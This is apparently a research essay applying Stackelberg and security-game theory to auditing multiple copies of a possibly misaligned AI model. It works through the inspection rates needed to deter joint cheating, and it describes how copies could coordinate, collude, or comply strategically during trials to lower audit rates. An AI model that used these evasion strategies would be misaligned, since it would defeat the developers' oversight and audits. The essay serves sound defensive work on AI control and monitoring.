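The lone player in these games has not committed to a strategy. If she were a leader who announced one, the coalition in odd man out would not need the shared coin, as in the game of the two sites. Once she has committed to showing one or two fingers with equal probability, both followers can show one finger every time, and she loses 1 on average. In odd man in, the followers can't learn from her announcement which of them should show one finger and which two. A public commitment can help followers match their actions, but they need some other way to divide different roles between them.

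In the inspection game, two copies can cheat jointly without messages or even a shared coin if each is certain that the other will act as it does. They then only have to compare both cheating with both complying, and they do better to cheat when inspection rates are below those needed to deter joint cheating. However, they need good reason to expect the same choice from each other, and shared weights do not guarantee the same choice if their inputs differ.

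People coordinate easily when they can communicate freely. In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) had volunteers play the penny game once, with a circle and a square in place of heads and tails. The two allies earned $7.50 each if all three players matched, and the third player earned $15 otherwise. The players were anonymous and could exchange public and private messages by computer for 15 minutes before choosing.

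The allies chose the same figure in 59 of 69 plays and won 31 times, or 45% of the time. If they had randomised evenly and separately, they would have matched half the time and won a quarter of the time. If they had chosen their figure by a shared coin flip, they would have won half the time, which is not significantly different from the observed rate. Their promises were not binding, but neither ally had any reason to break them, so the experiment provides little evidence about followers who would gain by cheating each other.

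### Identical copies without labels

Identical followers find it much harder to choose different actions than to choose the same one. Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023), in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, study teams whose members must all use the same strategy, for instance because no agent knows whether it is agent 1 or agent 2. In their simplest example, two agents choose 0 or 1 and fail if they choose the same number. Any deterministic strategy always fails. If each agent chooses 1 with probability p, they fail with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1/2, where they still fail half the time.

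Suppose exactly one of n identical copies must act. If each acts independently with probability p, exactly one acts with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). The derivative is zero when 1 − p = (n − 1)p, so the best choice is p = 1/n, which succeeds with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

| Copies | Best chance that exactly one acts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.387 |
| 100 | 0.370 |
| Limit as n grows | 1/e, or about 0.368 |

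Radio stations that share a channel face the same limit, because if two transmit at once, both messages are lost. *The Story of 1/e* (2022) proves that the best throughput of one common protocol tends to 1/e as the number of stations grows, even when every message has a deadline.

No copy can improve such a plan by changing only its own strategy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe two identical taxis that should serve two groups of passengers. The taxis get 2 if they split up and 1 if they go to the same group. If they must use the same strategy, their best plan is for each to toss a coin, which gives them 1.5 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, since a taxi whose partner is tossing a coin gets 1.5 on average wherever it goes. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every game where identical players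 share one payoff, a shared strategy that no small change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. They expect the symmetry this result requires to be common among AI systems with the same source code or learned parameters.

Identical copies may therefore prefer a plan that needs no division of roles, even when another plan is worth more. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots get 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Robots without labels would manage the second plan at most 38.7% of the time, so it would be worth trying only if its reward were more than about 2.58. This might reassure a developer if the harm she fears requires copies to take different roles, but the bonus in the inspection game requires only that they all do the same thing.

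The lack of labels makes such harm less frequent, but it doesn't lower the inspection rate needed to prevent it. Suppose two copies with a common goal gain 1 between them if exactly one cheats and the leader does not inspect it. They gain nothing if both cheat, and lose 9 for each cheat she inspects. If labels let them choose one copy to cheat, they expect 1 − 10x at inspection rate x, so she needs a rate of 1/10 to deter them. At a rate of 5%, they would expect 0.5 with labels. Without labels, their best plan is for each to cheat 26% of the time, which gives them only 0.13. But even just below 1/10, they can still gain a little by cheating very rarely, because both then almost never cheat at once, so she still needs a rate of 1/10 to deter them completely.

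Repetition quickly weakens the obstacle if the copies can randomise. In *Repeated Games, Optimal Channel Capture, and Open Problems for Slotted Multiple Access*, Neely (2021) considers two identical users who share a channel for many rounds and see after each round who transmitted. If their algorithm is deterministic, they never succeed, because they make the same choice in the first round, so they have the same history in the second, and so on. If they toss coins, they first make different choices after two rounds on average. They can then take turns, using the record of who transmitted in that round to decide who goes first. With three users who learn how many transmitted, the first success comes even sooner on average, since any two-against-one split singles out one user.

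Talking before acting has a similar effect. Moreno and Wooders describe two identical firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Without communication, each enters with probability 1/2, so exactly one enters half the time. If both first announce an intention, and follow the announcements whenever they differ, exactly one enters with probability 11/16. Each firm would rather be the one that enters, so both announce "enter" too often, with probability 3/4. Two copies with a common goal could each announce "enter" half the time, which would raise the chance that exactly one enters to 3/4 after one round of announcements and 7/8 after two.

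Copies can also get labels from their inputs. Emmons and colleagues point out that agents with one shared strategy need not behave identically, because the strategy can depend on what each agent observes. If one copy is writing code and another is reviewing it, each copy can tell its role from its task. A developer who relies on copies being unable to divide a job would therefore have to give them inputs with no differences they could use, which few useful divisions of labour would allow.

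## What have security games shown about colluding attackers?

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a Stackelberg model to decide where to place checkpoints and dog teams, and the US air marshals have used another to choose which flights to guard. Both models are security games, in which the leader spreads a few guards over many targets. Guarding a target always makes an attack there less harmful to the leader and less rewarding for the attacker. Kim and colleagues propose this kind of game for AI oversight.

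Most research on security games assumes one attacker, or several that ignore each other. Some researchers model a single attacker with several strikes, which amounts to merging several attackers into one follower. Others let two attackers decide whether to work together, and have tested the resulting predictions on people.

### One attacker with one strike

A leader should use her best commitment if the attacker has studied her patrols, and a Nash strategy if it has not, because the game is then simultaneous. Often she cannot tell which is the case. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) found that when the attacker has only one strike, the leader's best commitment is usually also one of her Nash strategies, so she rarely has to choose between them.

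Suppose the defender has one guard for two targets, P and Q. A strike on P when it is unguarded gains the attacker 2 and loses her 1, while a strike on Q when it is unguarded gains the attacker 1 and loses her 3. A strike on a guarded target has no effect. If she guards P with probability 2/3, the attacker expects 2/3 from either target. As in the one-agent inspection game, she uses the same strategy whether or not she commits first, and only the attacker's behaviour changes. In the simultaneous game, it strikes Q a quarter of the time, which makes her guard equally useful at both targets, and she loses 3/4 on average. If she commits first, the attacker strikes only P under the optimistic rule, and she loses 1/3 on average.

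The result assumes that a guard who can be scheduled to cover a group of targets can also be scheduled to cover any part of that group. An air marshal who flies out and back covers two flights, so the assumption fails if the marshal can't leave one of them unguarded. In the games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated without this assumption, exceptions to the result were still extremely rare.

They also proved that the Nash equilibria of these games are interchangeable. Each player can work out any equilibrium and play its own part, and the outcome is an equilibrium even if the players had different ones in mind. Korzhyk (2013) explains in *Security Games* that without this property, players may need to communicate to reach an equilibrium at all. The followers in the two-site game have this problem, because if one aims for the equilibrium at A and the other for the equilibrium at B, they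 choose different sites and reach neither equilibrium.

### One attacker with several strikes

An attacker with two strikes can make the best commitment differ from every Nash strategy. Suppose the leader has one guard for three targets.

| Target | Attacker's gain, unguarded | Attacker's gain, guarded | Leader's loss, unguarded | Leader's loss, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
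| Y | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker can strike only once, it hits X whatever the defender does, because even a guarded X is worth more to it than Y. The defender therefore keeps her guard at X and loses 4, whether or not she commits first.

With two strikes, the attacker hits X and one other target. If both sides move at once, the defender still guards X, because a guard saves her 6 there and at most 5 anywhere else. The second strike goes to Y, and she loses 9 in total. If she instead commits to guarding Y slightly more than one time in five, and X the rest of the time, Y is worth slightly less than Z to the attacker, so the second strike moves to Z. Her loss at X rises from 4 to about 5.2, but she loses only 1 at Z, for a total of about 6.2.

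This commitment is not part of any Nash equilibrium, because once the attacker switches to Z, a guard at Y protects nothing and the defender would rather have the guard at X. In the game with P and Q, the attacker could divide its strikes so that the guard was equally useful at both targets, but here it can't because it always strikes X.

A leader who faces several strikes therefore has to judge whether the attacker knows her policy. In this example, she loses little by wrongly assuming that it does. If the attacker expects her guard to be at X and strikes X and Y, she loses 9.2 with her commitment and would have lost 9 without it. The opposite mistake is worse, because she loses 9 when she could have lost 6.2. Such examples are fairly common. In the random games with several strikes that Korzhyk and colleagues generated for *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, the best commitment was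 often not a Nash strategy.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium in security games where the attacker has multiple resources. The algorithm adds the leader's guards gradually and maintains an equilibrium throughout. They also prove that the equilibria are still interchangeable, but that the leader's best commitment is NP-hard to compute. For ordinary two-player payoff tables, by contrast, the best commitment is easy to compute, while nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium.

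The attacker's gains add up, so it only has to strike the targets with the highest expected payoffs. The leader has to decide which set of targets she wants it to strike. If her guards are interchangeable and each covers one target, she can solve a linear program for every possible set and keep the best answer. This is practical only when the merged follower has few strikes, because with 50 targets there are 1,225 possible sets for two strikes but about 10 billion for ten.

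### Targets that are worth more together

Adding up gains target by target leaves out the kind of bonus that makes joint cheating attractive in the two-agent inspection game. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) includes such bonuses. In its example, two nodes form a bridge in a network, and destroying one does little damage unless the other is destroyed too, which splits the network. A leader who valued the nodes separately would leave both unguarded, although guarding either one would keep the network connected.

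Wang and Shroff split the value of a set of targets into a part for each target and a part for each combination of targets. For two targets, the combination part is the value of striking both minus the values of striking each alone. In the inspection game, two agents gain a total of 10 if both cheat uninspected. Each would gain 1 by cheating alone, so the combination adds 8. When payoffs are separable, every combination adds zero.

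This way of counting can shorten the description of a game. If ten agents gain a bonus for every pair that cheats uninspected, the leader needs 10 values for single agents and 45 for pairs, instead of one for each of the 1,024 sets of agents that might cheat.

For attackers with a fixed maximum number of strikes, Wang and Shroff prove that computing an equilibrium is as hard as a problem with no attacker, which is to find the feasible set of targets with the highest total value when each target and each combination has a given value. An efficient method for either problem gives one for the other. If only single targets have value and the leader's only constraint is her number of guards, she can solve this second problem by picking the most valuable targets. It can also be solved in polynomial time for some tree-shaped and sparse networks, where few targets interact. For a developer, the pattern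 of links between tasks may therefore matter more than the number of copies.

### Attackers who choose whether to collude

Modeling colluding attackers as a single merged attacker assumes that they have already decided to cooperate. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, describes attackers who can choose whether to cooperate. Poachers may share the cost of storage and transport, and payday lenders in the US have formed partnerships with Native American tribes, which are exempt from state regulation. Such partners have separate interests, which a leader may be able to use to stop them from colluding.

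Planning for a Nash equilibrium doesn't protect a defender against attackers who collude. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review, notes that security researchers have paid little attention to this weakness because most of their models have only two players. It also questions whether standards such as coalition-proofness suit the field, since they allow any group of players to collude. Attackers who want money may form different alliances from attackers with political aims.

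*A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) models two attackers, each with its own set of targets. After seeing how likely the leader is to guard each target, each attacker picks one to attack and decides whether to offer to collude. If both offer, they split their combined payoffs equally, and every successful attack earns them a bonus ε, which the leader loses. Otherwise, each keeps its own payoff.

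It is always a Nash equilibrium for neither attacker to offer to collude, because an offer has no effect unless the other attacker matches it. A leader who relied on this equilibrium would be too optimistic. The model therefore assumes that the attackers collude whenever both strictly gain from it, and that they break any remaining ties in the leader's favour.

The leader's remedy is to guard one side more heavily than the other. Suppose each side of a park has one site, where a poacher gets 3 if the site is unguarded and −1 if it is guarded, and colluding adds 1 to the payoff from each successful attack. The leader has one guard to divide between the two sides.

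| How she divides her guard | Poacher on the lighter side, alone | Poacher on the heavier side, alone | Each, if they collude | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 37% and 63% | 1.52 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the leader divides her guards evenly, both poachers gain by colluding. If she divides them unevenly, the poacher on the more lightly guarded side would have to share its better prospects with a partner who has little to offer, so it refuses to collude and neither poacher gets the bonus. The leader's loss falls from 3 to 2 without any extra guards.

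Let δ be the gap between the two attackers' payoffs when each acts alone. If they would strike the same targets whether or not they collude, the one with the higher solo payoff refuses to collude once δ exceeds ε times the sum of their chances of success. That sum is at most 2, so a gap of 2ε is always enough to prevent collusion. Gholami and colleagues prove that this bound also holds when colluding would change the attackers' targets. In the park, each poacher's chance of success is 1/2 when the division is even, and the two chances still add up to 1 when it is uneven, so the collusion breaks down at a gap of 1.

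Unequal protection can hurt the leader when each side has several targets, because it moves guards away from where they do the most good. In simulations with a bonus of 3, Gholami (2019), *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries*, found that a small imbalance sometimes increased the leader's loss because the attackers kept colluding. Too large an imbalance also hurt the leader, because it weakened the protection of one side more than was needed to end the collusion.

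The leader also used unequal rates in the two-agent inspection game, where they forced the heavily inspected agent to comply and so removed the other agent's bonus. In the security game, unequal rates instead break up the partnership because the attacker facing the lighter guard does better alone.

Gholami chose the equal split partly because people in economic experiments commonly divide rewards in half, and says the algorithms can handle other splits. But a leader can't rely on any fixed split if the attackers can bargain. In the park, the poachers get a total of 3 by colluding and 2 by acting alone, so the one on the heavier side could offer its partner 2 and keep 1, and both would gain. Whenever colluding increases the total, some split makes both better off.

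### Tests on people

Gholami and colleagues tested the imbalance method on 700 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Each participant played a poacher choosing where to set a snare in a grid of nine places on one side of an African national park. Another poacher, "Alice" or "Bob", was on the other side. The screen showed the number of hippos and the chance of being caught at each place on both sides. Participants first decided whether to collude and then chose a place. They received $0.50 plus a performance bonus of up to $1.32.

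The other poacher was in fact a computer program, which was set to choose collusion when it was on the heavily guarded side and refuse when it was on the lightly guarded side. Participants could not talk to it or bargain with it. Gholami used two layouts, one with three guards and hippos concentrated along the middle of the park, the other with four guards and hippos concentrated in the centre of each half. Colluding added 1 to the reward for each successful attack. Gholami tried each layout with gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3, using about 50 new participants for each set-up.

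Gholami and colleagues calculated that rational attackers would stop colluding at a gap of 0.9 in the first layout and 0.8 in the second, and that the leader would do best at a gap of 1.5. If participants had been rational, everyone on the lightly guarded side would have offered to collude at a gap of 0, and no one would have at 1, 2 or 3. Instead, the share who offered fell gradually as the gap grew. Some refused when colluding would have earned them more, and many still offered when it would have cost them money. Participants on the heavily guarded side usually offered whatever the gap, as the theory predicts.

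A dislike of unequal outcomes might explain the costly offers, since sharing equally removes the inequality, but not why other participants refused a profitable partnership. With stakes of about a dollar, some participants may not have thought hard about the choice.

The leader did not always lose less when there was less collusion. In the second layout, she lost less at a gap of 2 than at a gap of 3, although more participants offered to collude at 2. The extra imbalance at 3 discouraged some partnerships, but she lost more from the weaker protection than she gained from the reduced collusion.

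### Planning for imperfect attackers

Gholami then fitted a model to the participants' choices and used it to compute a new patrol plan. In this model, attackers favour options that look better without always picking the best one. If colluding has an average subjective value of U and acting alone has a value of V, an attacker offers to collude with probability

e^U / (e^U + e^V).

This probability is 50% when the values are equal and 73% when colluding is better by 1, so a small change in the leader's policy changes it only slightly. A similar formula gives the chance that an attacker strikes each target. Since collusion needs both attackers, the model uses the lower of their two probabilities of offering to collude as the chance that they collude.

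The model also allows attackers to misjudge risk. It replaces the true probability c that a target is guarded with

ηc^γ / (ηc^γ + (1 − c)^γ),

where η and γ are fitted to the data. In the 2016 paper, γ was above 1 for every group of participants. In one group, those on the heavily guarded side of the second layout who declined to collude, η was 1.4 and γ was 2.2. They treated a 20% chance of meeting a guard as about 6%, and an 80% chance as about 97%.

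An error of this kind could make a policy that is only just strict enough fail to deter cheating. In the one-agent inspection game, a follower with that curve would treat an 11% inspection rate as about 1.4% and cheat. The leader would have to inspect about 24% of the time to deter it. These numbers are not estimates for language models, but they show how much the critical rate can rise when a follower knows the policy and discounts small risks.

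The fitted curves alone don't show that participants who offered to collude were less afraid of being caught. In the first layout, participants on the lightly guarded side seem to have treated a 50% risk as 17% if they offered to collude and as 80% if they declined. But the model also fits a separate weight on risk, which was almost five times as large for those who offered, so the two differences nearly cancel at that level of risk.

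In practice, the leader's average loss in both layouts was lower with the new plan than with any of the four plans for rational attackers. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in six of the eight comparisons. The two exceptions were in the second layout, at gaps of 2 (p = 0.26) and 3 (p = 0.051). In that layout, a leader might have done about as well without any model of behaviour by making the gap somewhat larger than the rational theory recommends.

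### Attackers with a common goal

The imbalance method works because each attacker compares what it would get alone with its half of the joint payoff. An attacker that cares about the total would instead compare the joint payoff with the sum of what both would get alone. In the park, the two poachers get 3 in total if they collude and 2 if they act alone, however the leader divides her guard, so if both want the highest total, they always collude.

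More guards would reduce the defender's loss, but collusion would stay profitable until she guarded both sites all the time. If the probabilities of guarding the two sites add up to C, colluding raises the poachers' total by 2 − C. Copies of a model that each pursue the reward for their own run might respond to unequal audit rates as Gholami's rational attackers do, if they also share their gains equally. If the copies all want the same outcome, a developer would gain nothing by auditing some of them less to divide them, and could lose from the weaker oversight.

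## What if all the followers share one hidden type?

In most of the games so far, the leader knows what her followers want. But a developer usually has to set an audit policy before she knows whether training has produced an aligned model or a misaligned one. If she runs fifty copies of the model, they may well be all aligned or all misaligned.

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower has a private type that determines its payoffs. The leader can't see this type, but she knows the prior, which is the probability of each possible type. She commits to a strategy, and then the follower, which knows its own type, chooses its best response.

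### One follower of unknown type

Suppose the follower in the one-agent inspection game is misaligned with probability 10%. A misaligned follower has the same payoffs as before, while an aligned one complies at every inspection rate.

If the leader inspects at a rate x below 1/10, a misaligned follower cheats, so she expects to lose 0.9x + 0.1(10 − 4x) = 1 + 0.5x. Inspecting at such a low rate is therefore worse than not inspecting, when she expects to lose 1. At a rate of 1/10 she deters cheating and loses only 0.1. She would need the same rate against a follower that was certainly misaligned. The prior probability of misalignment affects only whether she should deter cheating, and in this game she should whenever that probability is above 1%.

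With more types, the best policy may let some of them cheat. Suppose the follower is aligned with probability 90%, misaligned as above with probability 8%, and "bold" with probability 2%. A bold follower gains 9 by cheating uninspected, so deterring it takes an inspection rate of 50%. The leader expects to lose 1 if she never inspects, 0.29 if she inspects at 10%, and 0.5 at 50%. She therefore chooses 10%, although a bold follower will then cheat. She would switch to 50% if the bold type's probability were above about 4.2%.

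In general, write P(θ) for the probability of type θ and b(θ) for that type's best response to the leader's strategy. She chooses the probabilities p(s₁) of her own actions to maximise

Σ P(θ) Σ p(s₁) u₁(s₁, b(θ)),

where the first sum runs over types and the second over her actions.

### Why many types make the problem hard

Against a follower of known type, the leader solves one linear program for each follower action she might induce. With several types, she has to consider combinations of responses, and twenty types with two actions each have more than a million. In the inspection game almost all of these combinations are impossible, because any inspection rate that deters a bold type also deters a timid one. When the leader has many actions, the types may not be ordered in this way.

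Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that the general problem is NP-hard. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, found how closely a polynomial-time method can approach the best commitment. The leader can pick one of the K types at random and use the best commitment against it. Her guess is right with probability 1/K, so if her payoffs are never negative, she gets at least 1/K of the best possible value on average. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better, even when the follower has only two actions.

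The proof turns each point of a graph into a type. The leader wants as many types as possible to take a certain action, but she can never get two linked types to both take it. Her best commitment therefore reveals the largest set of points with no links between them. Finding that set is the same problem that makes pessimistic commitments hard to find against two followers.

A developer may be reluctant to estimate the probability that her model is misaligned. She could instead look for the commitment with the best worst-case payoff across the possible types. That problem is harder still. Letchford and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish games in which she can guarantee herself a payoff of 1 from games in which she can guarantee only 0.

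These results are about games in which the number of leader actions grows without limit. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best commitment can be computed in polynomial time if that number is fixed. The method divides the leader's strategies into regions so that, within each region, every type of every follower has a fixed best response. In the example with a bold type, the regions are inspection rates below 10%, from 10% to 50%, and above 50%. The leader's payoff is linear within each region, so a linear program can find the best point there. With n followers, K types, A follower actions and L leader actions, the number of regions is at most of order n^L K^L A^(2L), which grows only polynomially with the number of followers.

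### Types as followers

The guard who faces several gangs has the same problem as a leader who faces one follower of unknown type. De Nittis and colleagues, building on work from the 1970s, prove this equivalence by replacing each type with a separate follower. Scaling the leader's payoff from each follower by the probability of the type it replaces makes her total payoff equal to her expected payoff in the original game. For example, an agent with a 10% chance of being misaligned becomes two agents, an aligned one with weight 0.9 and a misaligned one with weight 0.1.

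The followers in the new game cannot affect each other because they represent possible types of one agent, which has only one actual type. If that agent is misaligned, there is no aligned version of it to interact with. The equivalence therefore does not apply to two real agents that each have a hidden type and can help each other cheat. For that case the leader needs a joint prior, which gives the probability of every combination of types.

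The joint prior for two agents might treat their types as independent, as if the agents came from unrelated companies. At the other extreme, the types are perfectly correlated, so the agents are either both aligned or both misaligned. Suppose each agent is misaligned with probability 10%. Let c be the probability that one agent is misaligned given that the other is. If the correlation between the types is ρ, then c = 0.1 + 0.9ρ.

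| | Independent types | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both misaligned | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Exactly one misaligned | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Neither misaligned | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |
| Partner misaligned, given that oneself is (c) | 10% | 55% | 100% |

If payoffs are separable for both the leader and the agents, the leader's expected payoff is the same in all three columns. Each agent's behaviour then depends only on its own type and its own chance of inspection, and the leader's payoff is the sum of the results from each agent. The expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are correlated. For example, if ten agents go uninspected and each is misaligned with probability 10%, the leader's expected loss is 10 under any joint prior.

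The developer's risk does depend on whether the agents' types are correlated. With independent types, at least one of the ten agents cheats 65% of the time, but all ten almost never do. With perfectly correlated types, all ten cheat 10% of the time and otherwise none do. A developer who could absorb one bad output but not ten at once has a payoff that isn't separable, and she would prefer independent types even if the agents couldn't help each other.

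### What a misaligned copy can infer

In the two-agent inspection game, the bonus of 4 for joint cheating gives an agent a reason to care whether its partner will also cheat, which only a misaligned partner might do.

Suppose the leader inspects each agent independently at rate x, and every misaligned agent cheats. A misaligned agent gets the bonus if its partner is misaligned, which has probability c, and if she inspects neither of them, which has probability (1 − x)². Its expected payoff from cheating is

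1 − 10x + 4c(1 − x)².

The leader rules out joint cheating when 1 − 10x + 4c(1 − x)² is negative, so the critical rate is the value of x that makes this expression zero. For independent types, the equation becomes 0.4x² − 10.8x + 1.4 = 0, whose relevant solution is 13.0%. A correlation of 0.5 raises the critical rate to 23.0%, and perfect correlation raises it to 29.7%.

With more than two agents, each pair that cheats uninspected earns the bonus. A misaligned agent then expects c(n − 1) misaligned partners, so c(n − 1) replaces c in the equation.

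| Agents | Independent types | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.0% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 15.7% | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 53.3% | 62.0% |

The last column repeats the rates for agents that are certainly misaligned. With perfect correlation, a developer who is 90% confident that her model is aligned still can't use lighter audits. The audits have to deter a misaligned copy, and that copy assigns probability 1 to its partners being misaligned too, whatever the developer's own estimate.

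The higher inspection rate makes deterrence worthwhile less often. At 29.7%, inspecting two copies reduces the leader's payoff by about 0.595, while leaving them alone reduces it by 20 times the probability that they are misaligned. If she plans for joint cheating, inspections are worthwhile only if that probability exceeds about 3%. With independent types, the threshold is about 1%. At a probability of 2%, she should inspect two independent agents at a rate of 10.6%, for a loss of about 0.21, but leave two perfectly correlated copies alone, for an expected loss of 0.4.

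The low rate for independent types depends on the agents not knowing each other's types. If two misaligned agents could prove to each other that they were misaligned, they would cheat at any rate below 29.7%. But both agents are misaligned only 1% of the time, so the leader might still choose a rate just above 10%, which deters any misaligned agent with an aligned partner. Her expected loss would be 0.39, less than if she deterred everyone. With perfect correlation, the same policy would give her an expected loss of 2.1. Disclosure is also risky for an agent whose partner may be aligned and may report it, but perfectly correlated copies don't need to disclose their type.

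### What one caught copy reveals

Correlation also gives the leader information. If she catches one agent cheating deliberately, the probability that its partner is misaligned rises from 10% to c, unless types are independent, in which case it stays at 10%. If types are perfectly correlated, she learns every copy's type from that one inspection.

This makes small audits surprisingly informative when there are many copies. If fifty misaligned copies all cheat and she inspects 5% of their work at random, she catches at least one of them 92% of the time.

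The strength of the inference depends on how good the evidence is that the copy meant to cheat. Suppose inspectors wrongly flag honest work 1% of the time and flag cheating 90% of the time, and that misaligned copies always cheat. If the leader inspects one copy's work and the inspectors flag it, the probability that the model is misaligned rises from 10% to 91%. If she inspects a hundred copies and the inspectors flag one, the 99 clean results make it almost certain that the flag is a mistake. But if misaligned copies cheat only one time in a hundred, she should expect about two flags from a misaligned model and one from an aligned model, so a single flag is almost no evidence either way.

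She might also withdraw every copy after catching one. If two copies both cheat, each then gets 5 if she inspects neither and loses 9 if she inspects either. Joint cheating stops being worthwhile at an inspection rate of 19.8% instead of 29.7%. For ten copies with a common goal, the critical rate falls from 62% to about 15%, because ten cheats give her ten chances to catch one.

For copies that pursue separate goals, however, the shared penalty can weaken the incentive to stay honest, because an honest copy whose partner cheats now risks losing 9 anyway. Both copies cheating remains a Nash equilibrium until the rate reaches 35.7%, although both would be better off complying. The penalty also has to matter to the copies, and a copy that cares only about the reward for its current run may not care whether the developer withdraws the model afterwards.

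### Learning the prior from experience

With n followers and K possible types, a joint prior assigns a probability to each of the K^n combinations, called type profiles. Fifty copies with two possible types have 2^50 profiles, about 10^15. If the types are perfectly correlated, so that every copy has the same type, only K profiles are possible. In this example, the leader then has two cases to consider, however many copies she runs.

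This difference might matter a lot to a leader who has to learn the prior. Personnat and colleagues study a leader who plays T rounds against n followers, whose types are drawn from the same unknown joint prior in every round. They measure her regret, which is how far her total payoff falls short of what she would get by always using the best commitment. If regret grows in proportion to √T, her average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of rounds quadruples.

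Their upper bounds on regret are as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| What the leader sees after each round | Independent types | Any joint prior |
|---|---|---|
| Every follower's type | √(min{L, nK} · T) | √(min{L, K^n} · T) |
| Only the followers' actions | min{√(n^L K^L A^(2L) L), K^n} · √T | The same |

They also prove that no method can do better than order √(min{L, nK} · T) in any of these cases.

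To choose a good commitment, the leader only needs to estimate her expected payoff from each commitment, which she can do well without knowing the probability of each profile. With 2^50 profiles, estimates of those probabilities from recorded frequencies would be too inaccurate to use. Because her payoff is linear within each region of strategies and there are relatively few regions, a moderate sample gives a good estimate of her payoff for every commitment at once. If she has only two actions, such as auditing a whole batch or leaving it alone, the bound for observed types depends on the number of copies only through a logarithm, whether or not the types are correlated.

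The joint prior matters more when the leader has many actions. If she may inspect any subset of fifty copies, she has 2^50 actions. When she sees the types, the number multiplying T under the square root is then 100 for independent types and about 10^15 for an arbitrary joint prior. The general bound contains K^n because that many profiles might occur. If the types are perfectly correlated, only K profiles can occur, and the same argument gives √(KT). The leader doesn't have to know in advance that the types are correlated, because her records contain only profiles that have occurred.

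All the bounds in the table assume that each follower's payoff depends only on its own type, its own action and the leader's action, which rules out a bonus for cheating together. Personnat and colleagues note that two of their results for observed types, √(nKT) for independent types and √(K^n T) for any joint prior, still hold without this assumption if the leader can work out which equilibrium the followers will reach. So when followers gain by colluding, the guarantee for an arbitrary joint prior grows exponentially with the number of followers, and perfect correlation helps the leader a good deal.

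A developer may not be playing the game these bounds describe, which requires a fresh draw of types each round. If the weights fix the type, a developer who runs one model for a year has made only one draw, and she can't learn from a thousand further jobs how often training produces misaligned models. She also rarely sees the types. She may not even see all the actions, because she sees cheating only where she audits or where the damage becomes obvious.

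Her problem is closer to one that Letchford and colleagues solve in an appendix, in which the follower always has the same type and the leader knows the payoffs of all K possible types. She tries the best commitment against each possible type once and keeps the one that gave her the highest payoff. After K rounds she has found her best commitment, because one of the commitments she tried was the best against the follower's true type.

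### Types the leader has never thought of

All of this assumes the leader can list the types and their payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for a single follower whose type changes from round to round. In its setting, the leader knows neither the types' payoffs nor their probabilities.

If the leader sees only the follower's actions, she may learn almost nothing useful in any realistic time. For every learning method there is a game, with a small fixed number of actions and types, in which regret grows like 2^(2B), where B is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, that is about 2^64, or 18 billion billion. In these games, only one small region of commitments gives the leader a positive payoff. Every commitment outside it produces identical responses,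 which give her no information about where the region is, so she has to search the possible regions one by one.

If she also sees the follower's type after each round, regret of order √T is possible again, though it still grows exponentially with the number of leader actions. At each stage, Bollini and colleagues' method estimates how common the types are, ignores those too rare to matter, and learns how the remaining types respond. It then discards the commitments found to be poor and halves the allowed error.

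The negative result is a worst case, and audits may be much easier. Letchford and colleagues show that a leader can learn the responses of a single unknown type fairly quickly if no region that matters is tiny. In the one-agent inspection game, every rate above the critical one deters cheating, so the region that deters it is large. The inspector could find the critical rate by bisection, starting at 50%, then lowering the rate after compliance and raising it after cheating. Seven trials would locate the critical rate to within one percentage point.

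This works only if the follower ignores the future. A follower that expected to face the same leader again would comply in every trial and bring the rate below 1%. With a true critical rate of 10%, it would give up about 2.8 in total during the trials and, on average, recover that by cheating on the next four tasks. Letchford and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a new follower in each round. Copies of one model resemble new followers because each session starts afresh, but if they share a lasting goal, an early copy has a reason to comply for the benefit of later ones.

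### Do copies of one model share a type?

Shared weights are the main reason to expect perfectly correlated types, but a copy's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its tools and what it has read during the session. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* distinguishes between having the same weights, the same prompt and context, and the same training incentives. In a debate between two AI systems before an AI judge, all three may share weights, but only the two debaters have similar prompts. Training also rewards the debaters and the judge for different things.

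Two copies can have the same type but different goals. If every misaligned copy wants high reward for its own run, the types are perfectly correlated, yet one copy may gain at another's expense. The calculation for two agents requires only that both are misaligned and that each benefits when the other cheats too.

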